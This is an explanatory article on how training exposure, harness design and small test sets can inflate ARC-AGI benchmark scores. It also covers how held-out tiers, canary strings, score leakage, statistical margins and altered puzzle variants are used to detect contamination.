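Companies rarely say what their models trained on. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), OpenAI said it had trained the o3 model that ARC Prize tested in December 2024 on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of the 400 puzzles, but shared no other details. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not tell how much the puzzles had contributed to the scores of 76% and 88%.

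OpenAI was allowed to do this because the training set is meant for training and the hidden puzzles have different rules. The 300 puzzles would also be a sparse sample, covering only 0.24% of the three-operation rules in the toy calculation. But it is unclear from the disclosure whether o3 had also trained on generated puzzles.

OpenAI released a different o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize reported that it had no direct training on ARC-AGI, though some indirect exposure was likely. It scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. The lack of training on the 300 puzzles may not explain the whole drop, because OpenAI had also changed the underlying model, reduced the computing power available during the test, and tuned the model for chat, any of which could have lowered the score.

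In its April post, ARC Prize also says the earlier model was trained on 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". Taken literally, this could include evaluation puzzles as well as training ones. The December wording is more specific and probably more reliable.

NVARC is a much clearer case because the team published its method. Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget won ARC Prize 2025 with a score of 24.03% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The competition's limits on time and hardware ruled out long reasoning during the test, so they used larger models to do the reasoning in advance. Those models built synthetic puzzles in stages, and the team trained a small model with four billion weights on the results. During the competition, test-time training fitted the small model to each puzzle's examples.

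NVIDIA says that the final models "only needed to recognize and adapt patterns". The foundation suspects the leading commercial models of doing something very similar, but NVARC did it openly and within the rules. Even with 103,000 synthetic puzzles and millions of altered copies, the system failed on about three quarters of the hidden test.

### Help from designers and help found during the test

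Designers can also put what they know into the harness without changing the model's weights. In the most extreme case, the harness contains the answers. The foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying recorded human moves. It did this to show why it never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard.

Most harnesses are harder to judge. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Schema, a harness that has a model write each game's workings as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games by itself and 95.35% with Schema. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 98.98%. This method is a sensible way to approach almost any unfamiliar game, but the designers had access to the public games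 while they built the harness, and the score doesn't show how much this helped. Schema also reran any game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result.

Extra advice from designers can make an agent worse. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs, which won an ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize, found that hand-crafted tools hurt its agent. The team attributed its gains to better base models and image input.

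An agent that can browse the web might find the answer there. Running the test offline prevents this. Yi-Chia Chen's winning ARC-AGI-2 score came from an offline evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). The foundation has less control over commercial models. It gives them no tools in its official ARC-AGI-3 runs, but acknowledges that a model could be using its company's own tools without the foundation being able to see it.

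An agent needs to save notes during a game because it can't make progress without remembering what it has learned. Frieder's agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts, and ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry its chosen notes through a game. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure this kind of learning. But if an agent kept its notes for a second attempt at the same game, it would begin with the rules already worked out. ARC Prize's human testers had one attempt at each game, so an agent should start with empty files if its score is to be compared with theirs.

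### Task-specific and domain-specific overfitting

*ARC-AGI-3* names two kinds of preparation to discount. Task-specific overfitting occurs when someone builds an agent using knowledge of particular public games, then evaluates it on the same games. Domain-specific overfitting occurs when someone builds an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, by training it on many synthetic lookalikes or by putting suitable strategies into its harness. The harness that replays human moves is an example of task-specific overfitting, while a model trained through the generate-and-train loop on invented games would be domain-specific.

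Testing on hidden games prevents most task-specific overfitting, but much less of the domain-specific kind. For example, "Press each key once and see what moves" is good advice for nearly any game in the benchmark, including games the person giving it has never seen.

On its official leaderboard, the foundation therefore aims to discount targeted preparation "to the extent possible". It can refuse to use a special harness, but it cannot inspect what a commercial model trained on. Its definition also depends on what an agent was created to do. Suppose a company trained a general model on a huge mixture of material that happened to include a million ARC-like games. The company would not have created the model specifically for ARC-AGI-3, which matters when judging whether it behaved fairly, but the model would have the same advantage as one trained on those games deliberately.

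### When practice counts as contamination

Practice on similar puzzles can reasonably count as ordinary learning. NVARC's model solved puzzles that its developers had no access to, so it must have gained some real skill. The foundation publishes puzzles for training, and in 2025 it gave first place in its competition to a team that had generated thousands more.

In practical work, people usually want a system that has trained on similar tasks. Chollet and colleagues argue that AI can reliably automate fields where a model has enough knowledge and its answers can be checked. A programmer has no reason to object if a coding assistant has trained on millions of similar programs. There is also no obvious point at which learning turns into contamination. A few hundred puzzles mostly teach the format, while a few million may cover the whole family of puzzles.

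Chollet and colleagues say the defining characteristic of ARC-AGI is that nobody should be able to prepare for any of its tasks. The benchmark uses grid puzzles to test a broader ability, so if practice raises a model's score without making it better at problems it hasn't practised, the score has become a worse measure of that ability. Such practice also makes comparisons with people misleading. The foundation's human testers had no task-specific training, so matching them after a million practice puzzles doesn't show that a model learns as quickly as they do.

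Much of the disagreement depends on what people use the score to claim. Practising on ARC-like puzzles is a legitimate way to learn to solve them, so it is fair if the claim is only that a model can solve such puzzles. But if the score is used to show that the model can work out unfamiliar rules, practice inflates it to the extent that the benefits don't carry over to other kinds of puzzle. In that case, even an honest and fully disclosed method like NVARC's can produce a contaminated score.

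A developer could test how far the benefits of practice carry over by training two copies of a model, one with the practice puzzles and one without, and giving both puzzles from the practised family and from an unrelated one. If the practised copy did better on both families, it would have learned something general. A higher score on the practised family alone would be little evidence that it could handle new rules. Controlled contamination experiments use this kind of comparison, but outsiders cannot run it on a commercial model because they have no copy trained without the practice puzzles.

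## Designing a held-out test set

Evaluators cannot control what a commercial model trains on, but they can choose the test puzzles and decide who sees them beforehand. ARC Prize sorts its puzzles into three tiers. Anyone can download the public ones. The semi-private ones are unpublished, but the foundation sends them to outside companies' models during testing. The private ones are used to decide the competition, and competitors must submit their code for the organisers to run.

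The three benchmarks fill these tiers very differently. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, give the numbers for the first.

| Benchmark | Public | Semi-private | Private | Hidden puzzles compared with public ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 800 tasks, half of them for training | 100 | 100 | Not calibrated; private tasks turned out harder than the public evaluation tasks |
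| ARC-AGI-2 | About ten tasks for each private one | 120 | 120 | Matched for human difficulty |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 games | 55 | 55 | Deliberately unlike the public games |

### What each protection stops

A model can't train on the hidden puzzles and their answers as long as they stay secret. For the semi-private tier, that secrecy depends on contracts. ARC Prize requires companies to agree to keep none of the test data, and it leaves web search off because a search could leak part of a puzzle. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required data retention. The foundation's results table has since listed scores for that model. Each run adds to the exposure, and the published semi-private results for GPT-6 Astra alone come from 12 runs. Outsiders can't check that a company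 deleted every copy.

The foundation also tries to choose companies with little reason to cheat. It accepts commercial models only from companies that earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that paying customers push a company towards models that are useful in general. Its president, Greg Kamradt, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that it always asks companies whether they have explicitly trained on ARC, and how. This helps with transparency, but the foundation has to trust the companies' answers.

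Offline testing gives stronger protection than a contract. In the 2024 competition, entries had under 12 hours to attempt the 100 private tasks on a machine with one graphics card and no internet access. A program run this way can't look up answers or send puzzles out, but it can still use everything it learned beforehand. MindsAI, the highest-scoring team, had trained its model on the public evaluation tasks and on synthetic puzzles. Offline testing also excludes the leading commercial models, which run on their companies' own computers, and this is why ARC Prize needs a semi-private tier.

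Evaluators can get some of the benefit of secrecy by using puzzles written after a model's training data ends, since the model cannot have read them. This protection lasts only until the next model arrives, and a company may keep adjusting the current one with newer material. The format can also become familiar while the test puzzles stay hidden. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, so it could have prepared the model for that kind of game without having the test games. Developers had seen the basic format even before the March 2026 launch, because ARC Prize released three preview games in July 2025.

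Every file in a published puzzle set can include the same marker string, a long random sequence of characters. Developers can keep the puzzles out of their training data by discarding any document that contains the string. Evaluators can also give a model the first half of the string and see whether it supplies the rest. A model has almost no chance of guessing 16 random characters, so one that gets them right has almost certainly trained on a document containing the string.

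Filtering is voluntary, though, and works only on copies that still have the marker string. A copy of a grid puzzle loses it when someone posts a screenshot, retypes the digits in a forum, or converts the files to another format. A model may therefore have trained on the puzzles even if it can't complete the string, and completing it doesn't show that the model learned anything useful about the answers.

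Newly written puzzles have no older copies that could appear in training data, but they are expensive to make. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize hired eleven game developers, tested 414 candidate games on people and kept 135. For ARC-AGI-2, it put most newly written tasks in the hidden sets and left already public tasks where they were. It also releases a new benchmark roughly once a year, so older hidden sets matter less as their exposure grows. A new puzzle can still resemble old ones. ARC Prize publishes its design rules, including the kinds of knowledge a game may require and the minimum number of levels, which would help anyone generate realistic practice games.

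### What a returned score gives away

Each score reported on a hidden test set reveals a little information about its tasks. The 100 private tasks in ARC-AGI-1 stayed the same from 2019, and all four competitions up to 2024 used them for the running leaderboard. Chollet and colleagues estimate that entrants received on the order of 10,000 scores. The true number may be higher, since the 2024 competition alone drew 17,789 entries.

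If every task counts as simply right or wrong, a score on 100 tasks has 101 possible values, from 0 to 100. The most it can reveal is:

```
log2(101)  ≈  6.7 bits
```

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The competition seems to have given half marks too, since the winning score in 2024 was 53.5%. That would allow 201 possible scores and raise the limit to 7.7 bits.

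A single score carries at most about 6.7 bits, while a ten-by-ten answer grid in ten colours can hold 332, so one score reveals very little about any answer. Ten thousand scores could in theory carry about 67,000 bits, twice the amount needed to specify 100 such grids. In practice they carried far less, because most entries are small changes to earlier ones and their scores are easy to predict. Rival teams also have little reason to pool what they learn.

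Competitors can learn about hidden puzzles from their scores because their programs have access to the puzzles. Suppose a program solves 40 puzzles. The competitor adds a line that leaves the answer blank whenever a puzzle contains magenta, and the score falls to 31, so nine of the solved puzzles must contain magenta. The competitor could test for large grids, symmetrical outputs, or anything else a program can check in the same way, then concentrate on whatever is common. Chollet and colleagues describe inference from score changes as a risk and don't accuse any team of doing it on purpose.

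Picking the best of many entries can have a similar effect even if nobody intends it. If 100 versions of a solver each have an even chance of solving any task, independently of the others, they will average 50%, but the best will typically score about 62%. A team that keeps this version has fitted its solver to the hidden set by luck, and on a fresh set it will probably score about 50%. Real versions of one solver tend to succeed on the same tasks, which makes the effect smaller.

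In the 2020 competition, the best entry solved 20% of the private tasks and all the entries together solved 49%, so choosing the right entry for each task would have more than doubled the top score. Chollet and colleagues treat 49% as a score that simple search could have reached by combining all the entries. But a combined program would still need a way to choose which entry's answer to submit for each task, and the hidden set is not supposed to reveal which answer is correct.

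It is unclear how much reuse inflated the ARC-AGI-1 scores. Two winning solvers allow a rough check because ARC Prize also has results for them on the semi-private set, which it introduced only in mid-2024. Chollet and colleagues report that the 2024 winner scored 56% on the semi-private tasks and 53.5% on the private ones, while the 2020 winner scored 17% and 20% respectively. If the 2024 winner had been badly overfitted to the private set, it should have scored lower on the newer tasks, but it scored slightly higher. With only 100 tasks in each set, this comparison could easily miss an effect of a few points.

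ARC Prize changed the procedure for its 2025 competition. The running leaderboard used the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and Chollet and colleagues scored entries on the private tasks only once, after the competition closed. Teams also had to publish their code before they saw that final score, so they couldn't use it to improve their entries. Running scores still leaked information, but now about the semi-private set, which already risked exposure to commercial models.

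For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation publishes game-by-game results for the 25 public games but only total scores on the hidden sets, as Stanford's AIMS Lab notes in its *ARC-AGI-3* catalogue entry. A single total reveals much less than 55 separate results would, but it also means outsiders can't see which hidden games a model failed.

### The Duke harness experiment

When the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, it kept most of the public set from them. They worked from three games, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes:

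- In LS20, the player moves around a map and transforms a symbol until it matches another.
- In FT09, the player reproduces patterns that sometimes overlap.
- In VC33, the player shifts volume between objects to bring them to set heights.

A frame has 4,096 cells, so a full history of the game soon becomes too long for a model to process at once. One of the harnesses, from a small team at Duke University, let the model write Python code to search its past actions and extract the parts it needed. With it, the model solved all three practice games in about as many actions as people took.

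*ARC-AGI-3* reports how Claude Opus 4.6 then did on two other games, with and without the Duke harness. The last column gives human results on the published version of each game, from ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Game | Among the three practice games? | No harness | Duke harness | People who finished the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR87 (a variant) | No | 0.0% | 97.1% | 6 of 12 |
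| BP35 | No | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2 of 14 |

The model stayed the same, so the harness must account for nearly all of the gain on TR87. The foundation reasonably concludes that Opus 4.6 could read the frames and send valid actions but lacked a strategy.

Only the BP35 result supports its other conclusion, that the harnesses' success doesn't carry over to unseen games. People found BP35 harder to finish, but at least 10 of the 14 players completed six or more of its nine levels. Opus 4.6 scored 0.0%, so it can hardly have got past the beginning, and the difficulty of the last few levels doesn't explain its failure.

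The foundation gives these two games as examples of an extreme split in the results, but two examples can't show how common each outcome was. There is one more clue. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent from the Duke authors, which searches game logs with Python, at 50.2% on the public games. Suppose that score covers all 25 games and the agent got full marks on its three practice games. Its average on the other 22 would then be:

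```
(25 × 50.2 − 3 × 100) / 22  ≈  43%
```

This is a rough estimate based on the authors' self-reported score, and they may have improved the agent after seeing more games. But it suggests that much of the benefit carried over.

The experiment worked as a held-out test because the other 22 games were still hidden from the researchers. Those games are now public, so nobody can repeat the test with them. By the end of July 2026, three harnesses on the leaderboard had scored at least 99% on the public set, but their designers could have studied every game in it.

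### Reading the gap between public and hidden scores

A solver that does much better on public puzzles than on hidden ones may have memorised the public ones, or the hidden ones may be harder. If the two sets differ in difficulty, the gap in scores doesn't show which explanation is right.

In 2024 ARC Prize treated a result as overfitted if the public and semi-private scores differed by more than 10 points. A system by Ekin Akyürek's team scored 62.8% on the public evaluation set and 47.5% on the semi-private set, a gap of 15.3 points. Jeremy Berman's system had a gap of 4.9 points, and Ryan Greenblatt's scored one point higher on the semi-private set than on the public one. Chance alone would rarely produce a 15-point gap with 400 public tasks and 100 semi-private ones. But ARC Prize expects higher scores on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks because they are easier, so even a solver that had never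 seen those tasks would probably show some gap.

If a model scores 80% on public puzzles and 60% on hidden ones, the hidden puzzles may be harder, or the model may have seen the public ones in training. Testing people on both sets can help separate these explanations. If untrained people score 70% on both, the hidden puzzles aren't harder in general, and prior exposure becomes a likely reason for the model's drop. If people's scores fall from 70% to 52%, about as much as the model's, greater difficulty could account for nearly all of the model's drop.

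ARC-AGI-1 had no comparable human data for its public and private sets. Two people had tried the private tasks, while the public evaluation figure counted a task as solved if any of ten online workers solved it. For ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation recruited 407 people, who made 13,405 attempts at candidate test grids. It then divided the tasks so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between the public, semi-private and private sets.

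Human difficulty is an imperfect guide to machine difficulty. A person can take in a 30-by-30 grid at a glance, while a language model has to read 900 digits, so two sets could be equally hard for people but not for models. The selected tasks also had only two to ten human attempts each, so the difficulty estimate for any single task is rough even if the averages are reliable.

The foundation's documents on ARC-AGI-3 disagree about whether the public set is easier than the private ones. The launch report, *ARC-AGI-3*, describes the private sets as "significantly more difficult for both humans and AI" than the public one. But in the November 2026 version of its testing policy, the foundation expects models to score higher on the semi-private games than on the public games. The report may reflect what the designers intended and the policy what they later observed, but neither explains the change.

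If a model scores the same on both sets, the first account implies that it did unexpectedly well on the semi-private games, which might suggest a leak, while the second implies that it did unexpectedly well on the public games, which might suggest training on them. Human results could help to decide between the two accounts. People finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts (42%), and a comparable figure for the semi-private games would show which set people find harder.

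The ARC-AGI-3 score includes one comparison with people, based on action counts, so a model doesn't lose points just because a level is long. A level the model can't finish still scores zero, however hard people found it.

ARC Prize now accepts submitted ARC-AGI-2 results only if the public and semi-private scores agree to within three points, which is a very narrow window for sets of this size. If a solver can do half of all such tasks, and the 120 semi-private ones are a random sample, its score on them will differ from 50% by more than three points about half the time by chance alone. ARC Prize also treats a narrowing gap over time as a sign that the semi-private set has leaked, but the gap will narrow anyway once models get close to 100% on both sets.

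### How much 55 games can show

The same kind of luck limits what a hidden score can show about a model's wider ability. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the 55 semi-private games with its standard harness, and 99.9% with the harness that preserves its reasoning. If the 55 games are a random sample from all the games the designers might have written, the usual 95% margin for the lower score is:

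```
1.96 × √(0.627 × 0.373 / 55)  ≈  0.128
```

That is about 13 percentage points either way, so the model's average over all such games could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 76%. The calculation treats each game as all or nothing. Partial scores vary less around the same average, so 13 points is the most the margin should be. The margin shrinks only slowly as a test gets larger:

| Hidden or public set | Puzzles | Largest margin at 62.7% |
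|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 public | 25 | ±19 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 semi-private | 55 | ±13 points |
| ARC-AGI-1 private | 100 | ±9 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 120 | ±9 points |
| ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation | 400 | ±5 points |

The 2025 preview competition judged its entries on only three hidden games, too few for this formula to mean much.

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026. A model that failed one game in 19 would still pass 55 games in a row about 5% of the time.

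Scores are uncertain even when the set of games is fixed, because a model may play the same game differently from one run to the next. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to "none" and 17.5% with it set to "low". The model played the same games at both settings, so an unlucky sample of games can't explain the difference. It could come from variation between runs or from the way the model takes notes at each setting, and repeated runs would help show which.

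Small tests also make it easier to report a flattering result. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of published systems, found that those tested on fewer than 100 ARC tasks had an average reported score of 65.6%, against 38.8% for those tested on 100 or more. The survey treats the 26.8-point difference as inflation, caused partly by random variation. But random variation lowers scores as often as it raises them, so it can't raise an average unless people select the lucky results or the easier tasks. The two groups also contain different systems, some of which may have been better.

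### Like the public set or unlike it

If hidden puzzles closely resemble public ones, scores on the two sets are easy to compare. Developers know what the test requires, people can confirm that the sets are equally hard, and a much lower score on the hidden set suggests memorisation. But this design also rewards training on a dense sample of similar puzzles, which raises both scores together and so leaves no gap to detect.

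*ARC-AGI-3* therefore recommends making hidden sets out of distribution, with a different range of rules from anything published. Its hidden games share few mechanics with the 25 public ones. The foundation also reversed the old balance, so hidden games now outnumber public ones by more than four to one. Practising on the public games should then help much less.

A test set that differs from the training puzzles may measure something other than the ability to work out an unfamiliar rule. For example, a model might have practised a puzzle in which one coloured cell fills a two-by-two grid. It would do well on a hidden test set that used the same rule on larger grids. A set that kept the small grids but required the model to complete a symmetrical pattern would test whether it can find a different rule. If a third set used enormous grids with dozens of colours, the model might fail because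 it lost track of the cells, and its low score would be little evidence of whether it can find new rules.

ARC-AGI-3 guards against this by changing the mechanics while keeping the frame size, the controls and the required core knowledge constant. At least two people with no prior practice also had to finish each game. This shows that the games are fair to people, but it doesn't show that a model fails them because it lacks reasoning.

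The designers can make hidden games unlike the ones they published, but they can't ensure that the hidden games differ from the practice games a company has generated for itself, because they haven't seen those. A company could invent thousands of mechanics beyond those in the 25 public games and happen to cover many of the hidden ones.

A test by an independent author gives a partial check on whether gains generalise. Witness is a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, a statistical tie with Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, although Opus 5 had moved well ahead of Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that gain may have been specific to ARC-AGI-3, or Witness may depend more on abilities that hadn't improved.

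An evaluator with enough money could write two hidden sets, one similar to the public puzzles and one unlike them, and test both people and models on each. If people did equally well on both sets but a model did much worse on the second, a likely explanation would be that the model had practised on puzzles like the public ones. However, with 55 games in each set, the scores of a model that gets around 60% could differ by as much as 18 points by chance alone.

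## Testing with altered versions of a puzzle

Most researchers have no hidden test set, but anyone can alter a public puzzle and test whether a model still solves it. A model that stored the answer should fail once a change makes that answer wrong, whereas one that inferred the rule should still solve versions that keep the rule and should detect when the rule itself changes.

### Four kinds of alteration

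Researchers use four main kinds of variant, and all of them can start from the colouring puzzle, in which one coloured cell fills a two-by-two grid:

- A changed surface keeps the structure of the puzzle but swaps its colours, turns or reflects every grid, or replaces the digits with other symbols.
- A new instance applies the same rule to a different grid.
- A new puzzle on the same concept has a different rule based on the same idea, such as colour spreading from a cell.
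- A near copy with a changed rule looks almost the same as the original but has a different answer.

The block below shows one example from each puzzle, followed by the test. The digits 2, 3 and 5 stand for red, green and grey.

```
                      Example                Test       Right answer

Original              1 0    →   1 1         0 0        8 8
                      0 0        1 1         0 8        8 8

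Changed surface       0 2    →   2 2         0 0        5 5
                      0 0        2 2         5 0        5 5

New instance          1 0    →   1 1         0 3        3 3
                      0 0        1 1         0 0        3 3

Same concept          0 0 0      0 1 0       0 0 0      0 0 8
                      0 1 0  →   0 1 0       0 0 0      0 0 8
                      0 0 0      0 0 0       0 0 8      0 0 8

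Near copy             1 0    →   0 1         0 0        8 8
                      0 0        1 1         0 8        8 0
```

The surface variant rotates every grid 90 degrees clockwise and changes the colours. In the same-concept puzzle, a coloured cell extends upwards to the edge. In the near copy, the colour fills every cell except the one it started in. The near copy's test input is identical to the original's, so only the examples show that the answer has changed.

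A solver that had stored the rule "fill the grid with the odd colour" would pass the surface variant and the new instance but fail the other two unless it read their examples.

Surface variants are the easiest to make. A puzzle that uses all ten colours and has no symmetry has 3,628,800 recolourings (10!) in each of eight orientations, or 29,030,400 versions. All of these versions share a single rule, so solving more of them gives very little evidence about whether a model can find other rules.

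The change also has to apply to the whole puzzle. Suppose the rule is that objects fall down. If a researcher rotates only the test pair, the objects in it fall sideways, and no solver could predict that from the examples.

### Generating and checking variants

Making new instances of a puzzle requires a program that contains its rule. *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024) provides such programs for all 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, in a collection called RE-ARC. Each puzzle has a generator that makes random examples and a verifier that works out the correct output for a valid input. An example is usable only if the verifier's output matches the generator's.

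Hodel wanted the examples to be as varied as possible, so RE-ARC drops restrictions that the rules did not seem to need, such as a fixed grid size. This is useful for training but can make a test unfair. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) gives the example of an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with three-by-three grids. Each row has one grey cell, and its position determines the colour of the whole row. RE-ARC's version has grids of various widths, divides each row into three regions, and colours the row according to which region contains the differently coloured cell. This rule fits the original examples, but a solver would have little reason to infer it from them. When Beger and colleagues had models write programs for the training puzzles, only about 3% of the programs passed when tested on RE-ARC's broader examples. A researcher could easily mistake failures like these for evidence of memorisation.

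Moffitt (2025), in *ARC-GEN*, instead wrote generators that stay close to the original puzzles. Each one can reproduce every original example of its puzzle, so it covers at least the range of the published examples. Moffitt used the generators to check entries in a 2025 Google contest for the shortest program that solves each puzzle. Entrants could have stored the published output grids in their programs, so the organisers required every program to work on hundreds of new examples of its puzzle.

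Verifiers need checking too. Beger and colleagues accepted a verifier only if it gave the right output on the original examples, on about 250 ARC-GEN examples and on 50 fresh samples. For 394 of the 400 puzzles, they found at least one verifier that passed, and they wrote verifiers for the other six themselves.

Researchers who want new puzzles on the same concept often start from ConceptARC (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023), which has ten handmade puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "count" and "extend to boundary". In *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues built a generator that makes more puzzles by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action. For instance, the layout might be a hollow rectangle with small markers inside and around it, and the rule might be to turn the markers inside it green. If the rule selects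 the markers above the rectangle instead, the puzzle becomes an "above and below" puzzle.

They made 100 new puzzles for each concept and reviewed all 1,600 by hand. About one in sixteen had an inconsistent rule or ambiguous examples, which they corrected. Without that review, flaws in the generated puzzles would have caused some of the models' failures.

### Results on new puzzles and new instances

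Mondorf and colleagues tested eight open reasoning models, which averaged 54.39% on the original ConceptARC and 31.18% on the new puzzles. The models may have trained on the original set, which has been public since 2023. But the new puzzles may also be harder. For example, ConceptARC usually shows a count as separate bars, while the new puzzles draw it as stripes over the input grid. Without results from people on both sets, it is unclear how much of the 23-point gap comes from each cause. The models ranked in a similar order on both sets. This would be expected if the new puzzles were simply harder, but it could also happen if the models had similar exposure to the old ones.

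Each new puzzle came with ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23%. It was inconsistent even though the puzzles were new and it can't have been recalling stored answers. So if a model solves a public puzzle but fails a new instance of it, that alone is weak evidence that it memorised the original.

Beger and colleagues found similar inconsistency on public puzzles. They took 20 puzzles on which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests of whether it understood the rule, then gave it ten new sets of tests for each puzzle. It failed at least once on 15 of the 20. Chance variation between runs may explain some of these failures. In two full runs over 400 puzzles, GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in the first run and 188 in the second, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups.

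### Comparing results puzzle by puzzle

Totals like 185 and 188 hide how many individual results changed. A researcher should therefore match each variant with its original. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 original puzzles and 65 of their variants:

| | Variant solved | Variant failed |
|---|---|---|
| Original solved | 60 | 20 |
| Original failed | 5 | 15 |

The model lost 20 puzzles and gained 5. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only these 25:

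```
(lost − gained)²  /  (lost + gained)  =  (20 − 5)² / (20 + 5)  =  225 / 25  =  9
```

If the alteration made no difference, each changed result would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and a statistic of 9 or more would occur only about 0.3% of the time (p ≈ 0.003). If the researcher treated the results as two unrelated groups of 100, the p-value would be about 0.02. The paired test is more sensitive here because it compares each puzzle with itself, so differences in difficulty between puzzles don't add noise to the comparison.

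The calculation needs one result per puzzle, because ten recolourings of the same puzzle aren't independent tests. A model that can't find the rule will probably fail all ten. The test can't show why the model did worse on the variants.

### The memorisation score

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) turned the same comparison into a memorisation score. It used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which.

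Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". Ben can't be telling the truth, because then Ann would be a knight who had said something false. So Ben is a knave and Ann is a knight. If Ben instead says "At least one of us is a knave", he must be the knight and Ann the knave. The two puzzles look alike and need the same kind of reasoning, but a solver that repeated a memorised answer to the first would get the second wrong. Xie and colleagues made sure that changing a statement always changed the solution.

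Their score multiplies a model's accuracy on the original puzzles by the share of solved puzzles that it loses after the alteration. In the example with 100 grid puzzles:

```
0.80 × (20 / 80)  =  0.80 × 0.25  =  0.20
```

This is the same as dividing the 20 lost puzzles by all 100. A model that solves nothing also scores zero, so a low score is reassuring only if accuracy is high.

The score ignores gains. If the model had lost 20 puzzles and gained another 20, it would still score 0.20, although its accuracy would be unchanged and McNemar's statistic would be zero. Random variation can also produce a positive score. GPT-5.4 lost 39 of its 185 passes between the two runs over 400 puzzles, which would give a score of about 0.10 without anyone deliberately altering the puzzles. Passing five tests at once is hard, so the figure for a single answer might be lower.

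A positive score therefore needs to be compared with scores on puzzles the model hasn't seen. Xie and colleagues could make this comparison because they trained the models themselves. The models' scores were generally higher on puzzles from the training set than on unseen ones, and reached roughly 0.5 on training puzzles with eight characters.

The score can also rise for reasons other than stored answers to particular puzzles. When one alteration redefined knights as liars, the models got almost every puzzle wrong, and Llama3-8B's score rose to about 0.8. The likely cause is that the models kept treating knights as honest, a habit from earlier training.

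A model with a high memorisation score may still have learned something general. As Llama3-8B trained for longer, its memorisation score rose, but it failed the altered versions of a smaller share of the puzzles it had solved. The score could rise because the model was solving many more of the training puzzles.

### When the alteration changes the difficulty

Replacing digits with symbols should not affect a solver that treats the digits as arbitrary labels. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested this on the public evaluation puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, for example by replacing 0 with an exclamation mark. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did substantially worse with the symbols. The paper attributes this to training on ARC puzzles in their usual digits. That is plausible, but language models are also trained on far more tables of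 digits than tables of punctuation marks, so a model that had never seen an ARC puzzle might also do worse with the symbols.

New puzzles can help separate these explanations. A researcher writes some that are as difficult as the public ones, then alters both sets in the same way. The table gives two possible outcomes with invented scores.

| | Public puzzles | New puzzles, outcome A | New puzzles, outcome B |
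|---|---|---|---|
| Original form | 80% | 78% | 78% |
| Altered form | 65% | 63% | 77% |
| Drop | 15 points | 15 points | 1 point |

In outcome A, the alteration lowers scores as much on puzzles the model can't have seen as on public ones, so it probably just makes puzzles harder. In outcome B, the extra 14-point drop on the public puzzles suggests that the model benefited from knowing their original form. As with held-out sets, people should also try solving all the versions, to check whether the altered public puzzles are simply harder.

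Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, ran a controlled comparison of grid sizes. They trained small models on puzzles from 123 generators and tested them on new examples of the same rules. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on grids of up to 15 by 15, scored 68.5% on other small grids but only 24.3% on larger ones. A copy trained on the larger grids scored 65% on them. The model could therefore learn to solve large grids, and most of the drop came from the difference in grid size between training and test.

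Difficulty mattered more for another model, T5Gemma. Even after training on large grids, it scored only 33.9% on them, compared with 45% on small ones. Nishat and colleagues caution that these results don't prove the models lack abstract reasoning. A model might have learned the rule but fail to keep track of positions in a long grid.

An alteration can also make a puzzle easier. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, with short strings in place of the grids. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level. Some of the games' logic was spatial and could not be copied exactly, but the result suggests that part of the original difficulty was reading the screen. If a model fails the original and passes an easier variant, this does not show whether it had seen the original.

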